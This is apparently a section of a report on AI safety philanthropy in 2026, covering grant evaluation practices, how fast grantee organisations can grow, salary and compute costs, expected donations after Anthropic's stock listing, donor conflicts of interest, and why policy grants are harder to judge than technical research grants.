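Several funders use AI to help evaluators, but people still make the decisions. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, recommenders often read AI summaries because the applications were so long. Zach thought he hadn't read a single application in full, and would have preferred shorter ones that people actually read. If several recommenders depend on the same summary, they may all miss the same problem. The fund's software also suggested improvements to recommenders' notes, based on seven features of notes that had been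 useful before.

Lightcone Commons gives evaluators AI tools and a budget for running models, and a screening team reads and tags each application as it arrives. Manifund has built Manival, an AI tool for evaluating grants. One reader of *Announcing Manival* thought extra capacity to evaluate grants was useful, and the tool seemed to them at least more useful than pasting proposals into ChatGPT. Manifund has also considered using language models to search a database of everyone in AI safety for people who should apply.

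MIT Solve, which funds social entrepreneurs, tested AI screening on its applications. The AI could reliably check whether a proposal was complete and fit the programme's subject and region, according to MIT Solve's *The Future of Grant Making*. It made inexperienced reviewers more consistent but barely sped up their reading of each application. AI safety funders would benefit only modestly from such screening if, like the Future Fund, they spend much of their time on borderline cases, which need the kind of judgement that MIT Solve left to people.

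### Follow-up of fast decisions

No funder appears to have published an independent audit of its fast grants or compared their results with those of slower ones. Coefficient Giving's reforms and Lightcone Commons are too recent for either. BlueDot asks for a short completion report within 60 days of the end of a grant, but the grantee writes it, so it is not an independent assessment.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* looks back at some early grants, mainly the successes. Manifund asked the AI model Claude to rank its past grants, then featured the top five and the eighth. One was $143,000 in 2023 for Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution, the recipient of the $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund estimates that if its grants were treated like shares in a start-up, its stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had budgeted for all its regranting.

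One big success can justify many failures, so it is reasonable to look at the best grants. But Manifund's estimate depends on how much another funder later gave, and that funder gave the money before Resolution's research could show whether it was well spent. If the stake is worth a tenth of the estimate, it covers only 15% of the budget. The estimate also leaves out any harm from the other grants.

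Speculation Grants allow a better comparison of fast and slow decisions, because the slower S-process later evaluates many of the same organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists about 80 organisations that had received Speculation Grants, totalling about $7.7 million. The S-process recommended at least as much as the Speculation Grant for all but seven of them. For those seven, the grants exceeded the recommendations by a total of $590,000, or 8% of the $7.7 million. The share could be higher, because these figures leave out any organisation that received a Speculation Grant but no later recommendation.

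The comparison measures agreement between two sets of evaluators, which is weaker evidence than the projects' results would be. In 2023, for example, SERI MATS had an $885,000 Speculation Grant, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants later recommended only about $346,000 between them. The quick grant may have been too generous, or the later recommenders may have underrated the programme.

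## How fast AI safety organisations can grow

An organisation with a new grant usually has to hire people before it can do much more work. In 2026 Coefficient Giving made several large grants to AI safety organisations that wanted to expand quickly. The table lists the grants alongside the four organisations' staffing plans. Kairos, the least familiar of the four, runs training programmes and supports student groups.

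| Organisation | Grant | Period | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $108 million, plus up to $52 million | not announced | 40–80 within two years |
| Redwood Research | over $70 million | two years | no published target |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | three years | about 30 to about 70 in 6–8 months |
| Kairos | $50 million | two years | 3 in January 2026 to 18 by December |

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, founded Resolution with members of the institute's alignment team and researchers from Timaeus. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that the last $52 million of the grant depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the research needs. This condition protects Coefficient Giving if Resolution can't hire enough good people, but it doesn't depend on whether their research is useful, which may take years to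 judge.

Epoch's grant looks like money for a bigger payroll. Epoch AI's *Our funding* reports $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, almost exactly a third of $68 million, so this is presumably the first year's share. Divided among 70 people, that is about $325,000 each, before any income from clients and other donors. Redwood's plans are less clear, because Redwood Research advertises technical, generalist and operations jobs but doesn't say how many. Its $35 million a year could pay for 70 people at $500,000 each, or for far fewer with a lot of computing.

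### Managers and calendar time

If Epoch hires 40 people and nobody leaves, 57% of its staff will have been there for less than eight months. Epoch AI's *Head of People*, a 2026 job advert, describes some of the work of hiring them. The new head would start with a team of five, including recruiters and a talent scout, and would have to warn the chief operating officer when a hiring round is going to run three months late, because other hires may have to wait for it. A delay of that length would use up more than a third of the time Epoch has allowed.

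New hires also need managers. With one manager for every six people, 40 hires require about seven more managers. Epoch can recruit them from outside, but they would be learning the job at the same time as the other new hires. It can also promote researchers, who would then do less research.

Suppose every four established employees can train one newcomer in six months, after which the newcomer counts as established. An organisation of 30 then grows by 25% each half-year and reaches 73 people after two years. Epoch hopes to reach that size about three times as fast. The assumed ratio is a guess, and good recruiters and clear procedures can improve it. Kairos quadrupled its staff from three to 12 in less than a year, but it only had to find nine people, and its programmes already needed very little staff time per participant.

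Coefficient Giving concludes that organisations should get money early, because more money later can't make up for lost hiring time. This is a good argument for paying before an organisation is ready to spend, but not for any particular amount.

### Senior researchers and trainees

Resolution says that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is one thing slowing funders down, and that its own recruitment may worsen the shortage. It doesn't plan to hire people so early in their careers that they need a lot of mentoring, and acknowledges that this could reduce opportunities for such people.

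Resolution's growth will overstate the growth of the field. If it reaches 60 people and half of them would otherwise have worked on alignment elsewhere, the field gains only 30 people. The other 30 may still do better work together than they would have done elsewhere. Resolution argues that research groups that compare ideas only every six months will have very few chances to learn from one another if superintelligence arrives within a few years. It is hard to tell from outside whether the benefit of working together justifies the disruption to the groups these researchers leave.

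Many people want to enter the field. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, MATS took 120 fellows that summer, its largest intake. It has moved to three programmes a year, and Berger has put its admission rate at 4–7%, compared with about 13% in summer 2023. SPAR, a research training programme run by Kairos, received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expected to accept well over 500 people, or somewhat more than 8%.

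These rates are consistent with a shortage of people who can supervise others, but hard to reconcile with a general shortage of people. MATS had about 100 mentors for its 120 fellows. It would need about 100 more to double its intake at that ratio, and many of the best potential mentors already have demanding research jobs at AI companies or safety organisations. Kairos wants to hire research managers to support SPAR's less experienced mentors, which would let more people mentor. It also reports that many of the new applications are weak. Strong applications have also increased, but more slowly.

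Some trainees become useful quickly. Kairos once thought its most promising participants would need one to three years before they contributed much, and now estimates five to nine months. If that is right, a two-year training grant can add to the workforce before the money runs out. The estimate covers only the top participants, perhaps one in ten at SPAR, and Kairos made it while expanding those programmes. Kairos has identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, and MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field. Some of these people might have entered the field without the training, and neither figure accounts for that.

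Kairos also thinks generalists have replaced researchers as the field's scarcest workers. Generalists recruit, organise events, run programmes and start projects. Without them, a research group that gets a large grant has to ask its scientists to do these jobs.

### Project Tailwind's search for founders

New organisations could do some of the work that existing ones would otherwise have to take on, but they need founders. In Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Muehlhauser writes that most activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI have no significant project working on them, mainly because funders don't get promising applications. His examples include technology to verify international AI treaties, software to prevent the theft of AI models, and policy advice in countries the field has neglected.

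Project Tailwind is a larger attempt to solve this. Coefficient Giving calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress" and pays a bounty for successful referrals of founders. It is also setting up a network of talent scouts and holding pitch days with other organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of grant:

| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000–$2 million | Test an idea and build a team over 9–18 months |
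| Seed | $2–20 million | Launch and expand over 18–36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | Back a world-class founding team or expand a proven organisation |

Founders can apply for their next grant before the current one ends. Someone whose idea is working after three months can apply for seed money immediately, which suits a field where time is short. Funding founders in stages also lets Coefficient Giving see how they work before it commits a large sum.

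The founder's job is hard to fill. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe may never find out whether their work mattered, whereas a company's founder can tell from revenue whether customers like the product. Coefficient Giving wants founders who can cope with that uncertainty and also hire, raise money and manage. It advises some applicants to start a team at an existing organisation rather than found a new one, where they would have colleagues and an established reputation. This removes the need for a founder but adds work for managers who may already be overloaded.

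Coefficient Giving especially hopes to attract staff from leading AI companies. A founder who used to build commercial products adds a leader to the AI safety field, but one who leaves a company's safety team or another safety nonprofit adds only the difference in value between their new work and their old work.

### Higher pay and more computing

Organisations can spend more without hiring anyone. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to consider larger computing budgets and higher salaries, and training programmes are already spending more on each participant. MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing for summer 2026, and offers $19,200 and $24,000 for summer 2027. The cost per fellow, excluding housing and other support, has risen by 60%, and three quarters of the increase is for computing. Kairos has $25 million a year for a team that it expects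 to number 18 by the end of 2026, or $1.4 million per employee, so most of its money must go on things other than its own salaries, such as workshops and student groups.

Salaries have risen partly because AI companies compete for the same people. OpenAI has advertised alignment research at $250,000 to $445,000 a year plus equity. A 2026 advert from Resolution, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, lists five pay levels from $236,000 to $930,000. Strong researchers typically join at the lowest level or the second-lowest, which pays $346,000. Timaeus was offering up to $200,000 in spring 2026. A researcher whose salary rises from $200,000 to $346,000 costs 73% more for the same hours.

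The raise is worth paying if the researcher would otherwise have gone to a company to do less useful work, or if it attracts someone who couldn't afford to join at the old salary. If the researcher would have stayed anyway, the raise mostly moves money from the donor to the researcher. A funder can't easily limit raises to people who would otherwise leave or not join, because colleagues doing the same job will expect the same salary.

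Even at $346,000 each, salaries for 80 people at Resolution would total about $28 million a year, so a $160 million grant leaves a lot for computing or for later years. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automating research with AI models, which takes large amounts of computing. If this goes well, Resolution wants to be ready to raise at least ten times its original target of $100–150 million.

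Money for computing may therefore buy research without new staff, and an organisation can spend it as soon as it arrives. This has become more plausible since late 2025, because models can now run experiments and prove new mathematical results. But Resolution also warns that models make mistakes that are hard to catch, and that choosing what to prove or test still takes human judgement. If a researcher only has time to check the output from $500,000 of computing a year, another $500,000 would produce unchecked results. Better automatic checks would raise this limit. Resolution is working on them but isn't confident they will be ready in time.

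A rising budget is weak evidence that an organisation is doing more work. It might double its spending by hiring twice as many good people, but it could also do so by paying the same people twice as much or buying computing power they can only partly use.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

Biomedical research in the United States went through a much larger expansion. Between 1998 and 2003, the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, grew from about $14 billion to $27 billion, an increase of 66% after adjusting for the rising cost of research. The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen examined the results in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (2008).

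Freeman and Van Reenen found no dramatic increase in good research. American laboratories published more biomedical papers each year, but the number had already been rising steadily and didn't accelerate much. Biology and medicine did not increase their share of American scientific articles, though their share of the basic research budget had grown. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that it is difficult to know whether slower funding growth would have produced more. Paper counts are also a poor measure of quality, and some of the benefits may have come later.

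Their explanation starts with adjustment costs, the costs of changing an organisation's size, such as recruitment, training and disruption. If these costs rise faster than the number of people hired, growing slowly is cheaper. For example, if the cost in a year is $5,000 times the square of the number of hires, hiring 40 people in one year costs $8 million, but hiring 20 in each of two years costs $4 million in total.

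Growing slowly also has a disadvantage, because 20 of those people start a year later. The faster plan costs $4 million more and gains 20 person-years of work, so it is worthwhile if a year of one person's work is worth at least $200,000 more than that person's pay and other running costs. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years faces a deadline that NIH did not, and can reasonably accept high adjustment costs. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that sharp increases are sometimes better.

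The worst effects came after the growth stopped. By 2007 NIH's budget had fallen 10.9% in real terms from its 2004 level. The agency cut the number of new awards by 20% between 2003 and 2006, and scientists submitted more proposals because each was less likely to be funded and they needed several attempts. Young researchers suffered most, because laboratories had taken on many graduate students and postdoctoral researchers during the boom, who were looking for permanent posts just as the money shrank.

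Rising pay can absorb research money as well. Austan Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that federal research spending considerably raised the wages of American scientists and engineers, especially in fields related to defence. Most research spending goes to pay, and the number of researchers grows only slowly when pay rises. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves might be 30–50% too high.

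A small model shows how much this depends on supply. Let *e* be the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by 1%. If a field spends its whole budget *B* on salaries, the number of researchers *L* grows in proportion to

*B*^(*e*/(1 + *e*))

The table gives the result of doubling the budget.

| *e* | Rise in pay | Rise in researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 26% |
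| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% |

AI safety employs a tiny share of ordinary software engineers and can hire more without moving the market wage, so for them it probably belongs below the bottom row of this table. Extra money for engineers should therefore mostly go towards hiring more of them. The top rows are a better guide to researchers who have already led a good alignment project, because training more of them takes years. Extra money for these researchers may mostly raise their pay, unless it brings back those who left for AI companies.

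AI safety also depends on one dominant funder, as biomedical research depends on NIH. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments have grown about sixfold in two years, far faster than NIH's budget did. If those commitments level off or fall, people now finishing MATS and SPAR could face the same crowded job market as the young biologists. Some people who joined the field during the FTX boom already have. Freeman and Van Reenen proposed adding a little extra to each research grant for a reserve that would support researchers when growth ended. Grants of two or three years give AI safety groups some of the same protection, if they don't commit all the money to permanent salaries at once.

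### Are there more projects than people?

Coefficient Giving writes that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them", but its grantees still act as if money matters. Epoch received $451,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the same month as it received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving. Resolution expects to need more money for computing, staff or both once it has spent its first grant.

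These statements are compatible because an established group already has managers, a payroll and research under way, so it can buy computing immediately and hire within months. A treaty verification project with no founder can't spend any money yet. But Coefficient Giving was again recruiting when it made its claim, and an organisation that says it could use more money rarely tells the donor what the last million dollars would achieve.

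Coefficient Giving's view that people are scarcer than money is the more convincing one for new organisations and senior posts. Among existing organisations, the large commitments of 2026 show that funders could place far more money than they gave in 2024, without waiting for many new founders. It is still unknown how much of that money will lead to additional research. Epoch plans to have about 70 people by spring 2027, and Resolution must show some combination of successful hiring and demand for computing to collect its last $52 million. If Resolution collects that money mainly because of demand for computing while senior posts stay vacant, that would support Coefficient Giving's view.

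## Anthropic's stock market listing and the money expected from it

Donors may soon offer much more money to AI safety groups that are still hiring for their 2026 grants. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026. It sold 1.127 billion shares in the offering at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The company keeps that money. Donations would come from other shares, which Anthropic, its employees and its seven founders have set aside or promised to give.

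### Who has promised what

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic owns the fund outright and hasn't announced when payouts will start. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% above a baseline. That baseline is reportedly the $83 offer price, so the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share.

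About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme for donating shares. The company adds three shares for every one pledged by longer-serving staff, and one for every one pledged by newer staff. The news site TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion, which would bring in about $53 billion in matching shares. If these figures are right, roughly two thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the three-to-one match.

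The founders hold about 1.69 billion shares and have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. At the offer price, the pledges are worth $112 billion. But Anthropic describes them in its listing filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom.

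All of this is in stock, so its value changes daily. The shares fell to $73.85 in the last week of November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 3 December they reached $123.18 before falling to $119.68, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). The table shows the value of the same shares, in billions of dollars, at four share prices. The employee figures are converted from TechCrunch's estimate, which assumed a price of about $95. Totals are rounded to the nearest $10 billion.

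| Source | $73.85 (late November low) | $83 (offer price) | $87.64 (23 November) | $119.68 (3 December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 63 | 70 | 74 | 101 |
| Employees' pledges | 18 | 20 | 21 | 29 |
| Company match | 41 | 46 | 49 | 67 |
| Founders' pledges | 100 | 112 | 118 | 162 |
| Total | 220 | 250 | 260 | 360 |

The total rose by about $140 billion in less than two weeks, more than 100 times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI work in all of 2026.

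### Why the money may take years to arrive

Most of Anthropic's shareholders can't sell yet because of a lockup, an agreement that stops insiders from selling for a set period after a listing so that they don't flood the market. For most of them it lasts up to 180 days, until about the middle of May 2027, and it could end sooner once the company reports its first-quarter results. Many employees also can't give away most of their shares before spring, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The founders' lockup lasts up to a year, though they can sell some shares after about 180 days.

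Selling will also take time. The table lists about 3 billion shares, more than two and a half times as many as Anthropic sold in its offering. If the holders all sold at once, they would drive down the price and leave less money for charity.

Many employees will probably use donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that let donors take the tax deduction immediately and recommend grants later. The law sets no minimum yearly payout, so an employee could put $10 million of shares into one in 2027 and leave the money there for ten years. Tax rules can also slow donations into these funds. One EA Forum commenter would give only as much each year as he could deduct, and put the limit for gifts of stock at 30% of income. At that rate, someone who earned $1 million a year would need ten years to give away $3 million.

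People who have just become rich also tend to give slowly. "They're busy," David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, says in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026), though he expects Anthropic's staff to keep their promises eventually. The founders have at least one less reason to delay than most newly rich people, because each can give away up to 98% of their stake and still help decide how the founders' controlling votes are cast.

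### AI safety's share

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much of this money will go to AI safety, but most of it will probably go elsewhere. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to keep its safety research inside the company and use the Public Benefit Fund for other kinds of giving. Anthropic has named AI's effect on jobs as one possible use, and the fund could pay groups of people directly. Anthropic's other recent commitments include $200 million for work on AI and the labour market, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area.

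Employees will choose for themselves where to give, and their interests range from global health to animal welfare. Some may give through GiveWell, whose top charities supply malaria nets and medicines. But the employees work in AI, and many took the job because they were worried about the technology, so they could easily give AI safety a larger share than other rich donors do.

Some rough scenarios show how much depends on that share. They leave out the Public Benefit Fund and assume that donors spend the rest evenly over ten years at the 3 December price. Employees' pledges and the company match would then supply about $9.6 billion a year. If 10% went to AI safety, the field would get almost $1 billion a year, about as much as Coefficient Giving planned to give in 2026. If the founders' pledges were included, 10% would be $2.6 billion a year, and reaching $5 billion would take 19%. At the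 late November low, 10% of that larger total would be $1.6 billion a year.

Money is also expected from other AI companies. In a widely shared blog post from May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. AI safety would need about 14% of that to get $5 billion a year.

### What the OpenAI Foundation spends

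The OpenAI Foundation shows that a charity's grants can be far smaller than its wealth. It gave away about $41 million in 2025. At the end of that year it had assets of about $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. About $140.2 billion of this was a roughly 26% stake in OpenAI, and the other $26.8 billion was rights to further shares.

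The OpenAI Foundation has since sped up its giving. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* by 钛媒体. The $1 billion is still only 0.6% of the foundation's assets.

Little of this is for AI safety. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who heads the foundation's AI Resilience programme, wrote that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people and "AI model safety", which includes independent testing, industry standards and alignment research. An even split among these four areas would give model safety about $33 million, less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI in August 2026 alone. The funder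 bulletin's forecast of $250 million for 2026 also includes biosecurity and young people, so it overstates the foundation's AI safety budget.

The OpenAI Foundation is giving large sums to other causes, including more than $125 million for public health data (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $50 million to 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). AI safety could get much more later. The foundation has promised a combined $25 billion in the long run for AI resilience and curing diseases, and Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, joined its board in September.

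### Who would direct $5 billion a year?

Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to move $30 million a year. At that rate, moving $5 billion in one year would take about 167 grantmakers. At his upper figure of $100 million, it would take 50. The 30 to 60 grantmakers in Hazell's estimate are already busy with existing grants, so their number would have to roughly double even if each new grantmaker moved $100 million.

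Donors could avoid some of this work by making large gifts to groups they know. Anthropic's staff often know the research well enough to judge it, although few have much time to spare. But the groups receiving these gifts would still have to spend the money. If each extra person cost $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, $5 billion would employ 10,000 people for a year, and Abramovitch estimated that the entire field had only about 1,400. Heavy spending on automated research could use some of the money that hiring couldn't. Otherwise the field would need years to grow enough to spend that much, so leaving money in donor-advised funds would do less harm than it seems to, unless transformative AI arrived first.

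Some preparation is possible before May. Coefficient Giving, Longview and Astralis all advise donors or run funds that donors can join. A hiring round started now could put new grantmakers in place around when the lockup ends. One commenter on the EA Forum suggested expanding the teams at EA Funds, which he understood were already overworked.

### Giving before the money arrives

Jeff Kaufman directs SecureBio Detection, which looks for new pathogens, and usually gives away half his income. In December 2025, nearly a year before the listing, he considered also donating some of his savings, because he expected money from Anthropic's staff to make later donations less valuable (Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*).

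In his example, other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000. He can give it all now, or give $100,000 in each year. The second $100,000 would raise this year's budget by 9% but next year's by only 1%. If returns are logarithmic, as Todd and Berger assumed, the gain from that $100,000 is

ln(1.2/1.1) ≈ 0.087 this year, or ln(10.1/10) ≈ 0.010 next year

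so it does almost nine times as much good if he gives it now.

The argument holds up well even if the new money is doubtful. Let *p* be the chance that it arrives, and suppose the charity otherwise gets another $1 million next year. The expected gain from waiting is then

0.010*p* + 0.095(1 − *p*)

which is less than 0.087 whenever *p* is above about 10%. If the money never comes, a donor who gave early has lost very little.

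Kaufman was especially keen on donations that help an organisation prepare to use more money, because in his experience programmes take time to grow. He regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

His example depends on the new donors liking the same charity. A commenter thought Anthropic money probably wouldn't help Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and so its supporters had no special reason to hurry. For interpretability research, the commenter suggested paying for training now so that more people could use the money later.

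Another commenter objected that large funders should already have acted on this reasoning. If Coefficient Giving expects later grants to do less good, it can shift its own spending earlier until a dollar does about as much good in either year, and an individual donor then gains little by giving early. The objection is sound in principle, but Coefficient Giving is short of staff and can't shift its spending as easily as an individual can. It also doesn't fund everything, so the case for giving early is strongest for small groups that it hasn't had time to assess or can't support.

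The same commenter calculated, when Anthropic was worth about $300 billion, that donors would have to give 3% of that value each year for effective altruism's total funding to grow tenfold, to $9 billion a year. At the listing's $1.5 trillion valuation, they would have to give 0.6%. Given the timing of the listing, someone who accepts Kaufman's argument should give before about the middle of 2027, and perhaps for a while after that if employees are slow to donate.

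### The danger of counting on it

An organisation that hires people before the money arrives takes a much bigger risk than a donor who gives early. If the gifts don't come, the donor has still paid for useful work, but the organisation has to lay off people who may have left other jobs. Several of Kaufman's readers doubted that the money would come. One gave Anthropic a 50% chance of never listing, and pointed out that young, fast-growing, unprofitable companies often fail. The same reader thought effective altruists should have been warier of FTX for that reason, even without knowing about the fraud. Another thought most people who become rich grow more selfish and find reasons to keep what they had meant to give, and knew of few people under 40 who had given away millions after a windfall.

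Anthropic has since listed, which partly resolves the first of these doubts. The second remains because few employees have yet had the chance to show what they will do. Organisations can still prepare in ways they won't regret, by training managers, working out what they would do with twice the budget, and deciding which donations they would refuse. Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving advised them to expect more attention from journalists and to invest early in "high-integrity conduct".

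### How the money compares with FTX's

Charities that receive Anthropic shares are much less exposed to clawbacks than FTX's grantees were. Employees earned their shares legitimately, and Kaufman told Transformer that charities could keep these gifts even if the AI industry collapsed. Anthropic also sells a real product and had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

Money that donors have only promised is less secure. The founders can change their minds. The Public Benefit Fund belongs to Anthropic, so if the company went bankrupt, its creditors could probably claim the fund's assets, and the shares would be worth very little. Even shares already in a donor-advised fund can lose most of their value before anyone sells them. A charity can safely spend a gift once it has the cash, but it would be unwise to sign a long lease based on a pledge. Donors can remove much of the risk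 by selling soon after the lockup ends, though they would give up any later rise in the price.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Some of the groups that want this money have the job of checking Anthropic's work. In February 2026 Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. The new version recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the update, noted that its employees "could be a major source of donations" for potential reviewers. This means a reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares may still depend on donations from people who do.

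The critics mainly fear that donors will favour work that suits Anthropic. They expect donors to fund model evaluations, alignment research and moderate policy proposals, but to give very little to groups that want to stop or slow AI development, such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has already accused Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic's interests and refusing to fund her group for that reason. An EA Forum commenter warned that groups that take the money could lose credibility with the public, because opponents could portray them as lobbyists for Anthropic's shareholders.

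Donors don't have to be selfish for this to happen. Suppose an employee has $20 million of Anthropic shares in a donor-advised fund and cares only about doing good. A law that slowed AI development and cut the share price by 10% would reduce the employee's future donations by $2 million, so even this donor would have a reason to hesitate before funding a campaign for it. Selling the shares would remove that reason but wouldn't change the donor's beliefs. People who think Anthropic is reckless are less likely to work there, so its employees will tend to favour groups that share the company's outlook even when they have no money at stake.

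Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford and a critic of effective altruism, thinks that paying people to hold you accountable always carries a risk, and that companies will find it hard to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry is accountable. But he trusts Anthropic's employees to keep most of their promises, and would be "very enthusiastic" about their using the money to improve their own industry, which they understand better than almost anyone. Their knowledge is an advantage in funding technical research, where a poor choice mostly wastes money, but it is less reassuring when the grant pays for scrutiny of the donor's employer.

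Recipients have adopted quite different rules, according to Transformer, which itself gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving:

| Organisation | Policy in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| METR | Refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions; says it is usually stricter in practice |
| Tarbell, which publishes Transformer | Refuses money from leading AI companies and their employees |
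| Epoch AI | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | No published policy on gifts from these companies' employees |

METR's rule allows donations from some Anthropic employees, but METR has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. The OpenAI Foundation is a harder case because it is a charity, but its wealth is OpenAI stock and it appoints OpenAI's board. A tester that refuses money from AI companies has to decide whether the foundation counts as an AI company.

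Organisations with strict rules on gifts lose less money if other donors make up the difference. If Anthropic's employees paid for more alignment research and training, Coefficient Giving could move some of its own money to evaluators and watchdogs that refuse gifts from AI companies. Employees could also give through Coefficient Giving or Longview and let them choose the grants, so that someone without Anthropic shares would decide who gets the money. But if most employees chose Coefficient Giving, the field would depend even more on one organisation's judgement.

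## Why AI policy grants are harder to evaluate than technical research grants

Grantmakers need different kinds of judgement to evaluate technical research and policy projects. Suppose two groups each ask for $1 million over two years. One wants to develop an interpretability method that uses activity inside an AI model to detect when its answers are false. The other wants to persuade a state legislature to require independent audits of the most powerful models.

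| | Interpretability project | Campaign for a state law |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the grant | Earlier papers, code, pilot results | Draft bill, sponsors, past campaigns |
| Success | The method works on new models and makes them safer | The law passes, lasts and reduces risk |
| Possible referees | Researchers who can repeat the experiments | Legislators, their staff and other advocates, often with a stake |
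| Time to first results | Often months | One legislative session or many years |
| Without the grant | Another lab may find a similar method | Other groups or a scandal may get the law passed |

Before funding technical research, a grantmaker can ask an outside expert to repeat a pilot experiment. A legislative campaign has no pilot, and although the grantmaker can read the draft bill and confirm that a legislator will sponsor it, the bill's chances depend on undecided legislators and on how opponents respond to the campaign. Other researchers can later rerun the technical experiments on different models, but nobody can rerun the legislative session without the campaign to see whether it changed the outcome.

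### Who gets credit for a law

The best-known account of these problems is *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review by the political scientist Steven Teles and the former foundation official Mark Schmitt. It compares two American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for a cap-and-trade law to limit greenhouse gases. Supporters of both spent years building coalitions, working with businesses and publicising their cause. Congress passed health reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck.

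Most policy campaigns fail, so a funder can learn little about a team from a single result. Suppose half of all teams are good and raise a bill's chance of passing from 10% to 20%, while the rest make no difference. If the bill passes, the chance that the funder backed a good team rises from 50% to 67%. If it fails, the chance falls only to 47%. A funder can learn more from an experiment. If good research teams get a repeatable result 60% of the time and weak ones 10%, success raises the chance that the team is good from 50% to 86%, and failure lowers it to 31%.

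Teles and Schmitt therefore advise funders to spread their money across many strategies, accept a lot of failures, and judge the whole portfolio over the longest period they can. This averages out some of the luck. But in the example, a funder that backed only good teams would need about 70 similar campaigns for an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that their success rate was above 10%. AI safety funders are unlikely to have that many similar campaigns to compare.

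Several groups usually work on the same law, which makes a grant to any one of them even harder to value. Suppose a bill has a 40% chance of passing if five groups support it and no chance if none do. If all five are essential, losing any one cuts the chance to zero, so each can truthfully claim the full 40 percentage points. If any four would be enough, losing one group changes nothing, even though the five together add 40 points. A funder considering a grant to one group needs to know which case applies, and the group has a reason to present itself as essential.

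Some contributors to a policy change don't work on that issue. Teles and Schmitt credit health reform partly to academic research on medical costs and partly to political organising around a broad progressive agenda. Technical researchers share credit too, but publication dates, citations and released code record who did what.

### Laws that may do harm

People who want AI to be safe can disagree about whether a law would help. Mandatory audits might uncover dangerous models, but they might also produce easy-to-get certificates that reassure legislators and delay stronger rules. Teles and Schmitt warn that a modest law can convince politicians they have dealt with a problem, exhaust the activists who fought for it, and alert the opposition.

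Suppose the audit law would do as much good as $10 million of other grants if it works, and an equal amount of harm if it backfires. An evaluator who thinks it has a 60% chance of working would value its passage at $2 million. One who thinks it has a 40% chance would value it at minus $2 million and should oppose the campaign. If the interpretability project is worth $10 million when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, the same two probabilities give values of $6 million and $4 million, so both evaluators would be willing to pay $1 million for the project.

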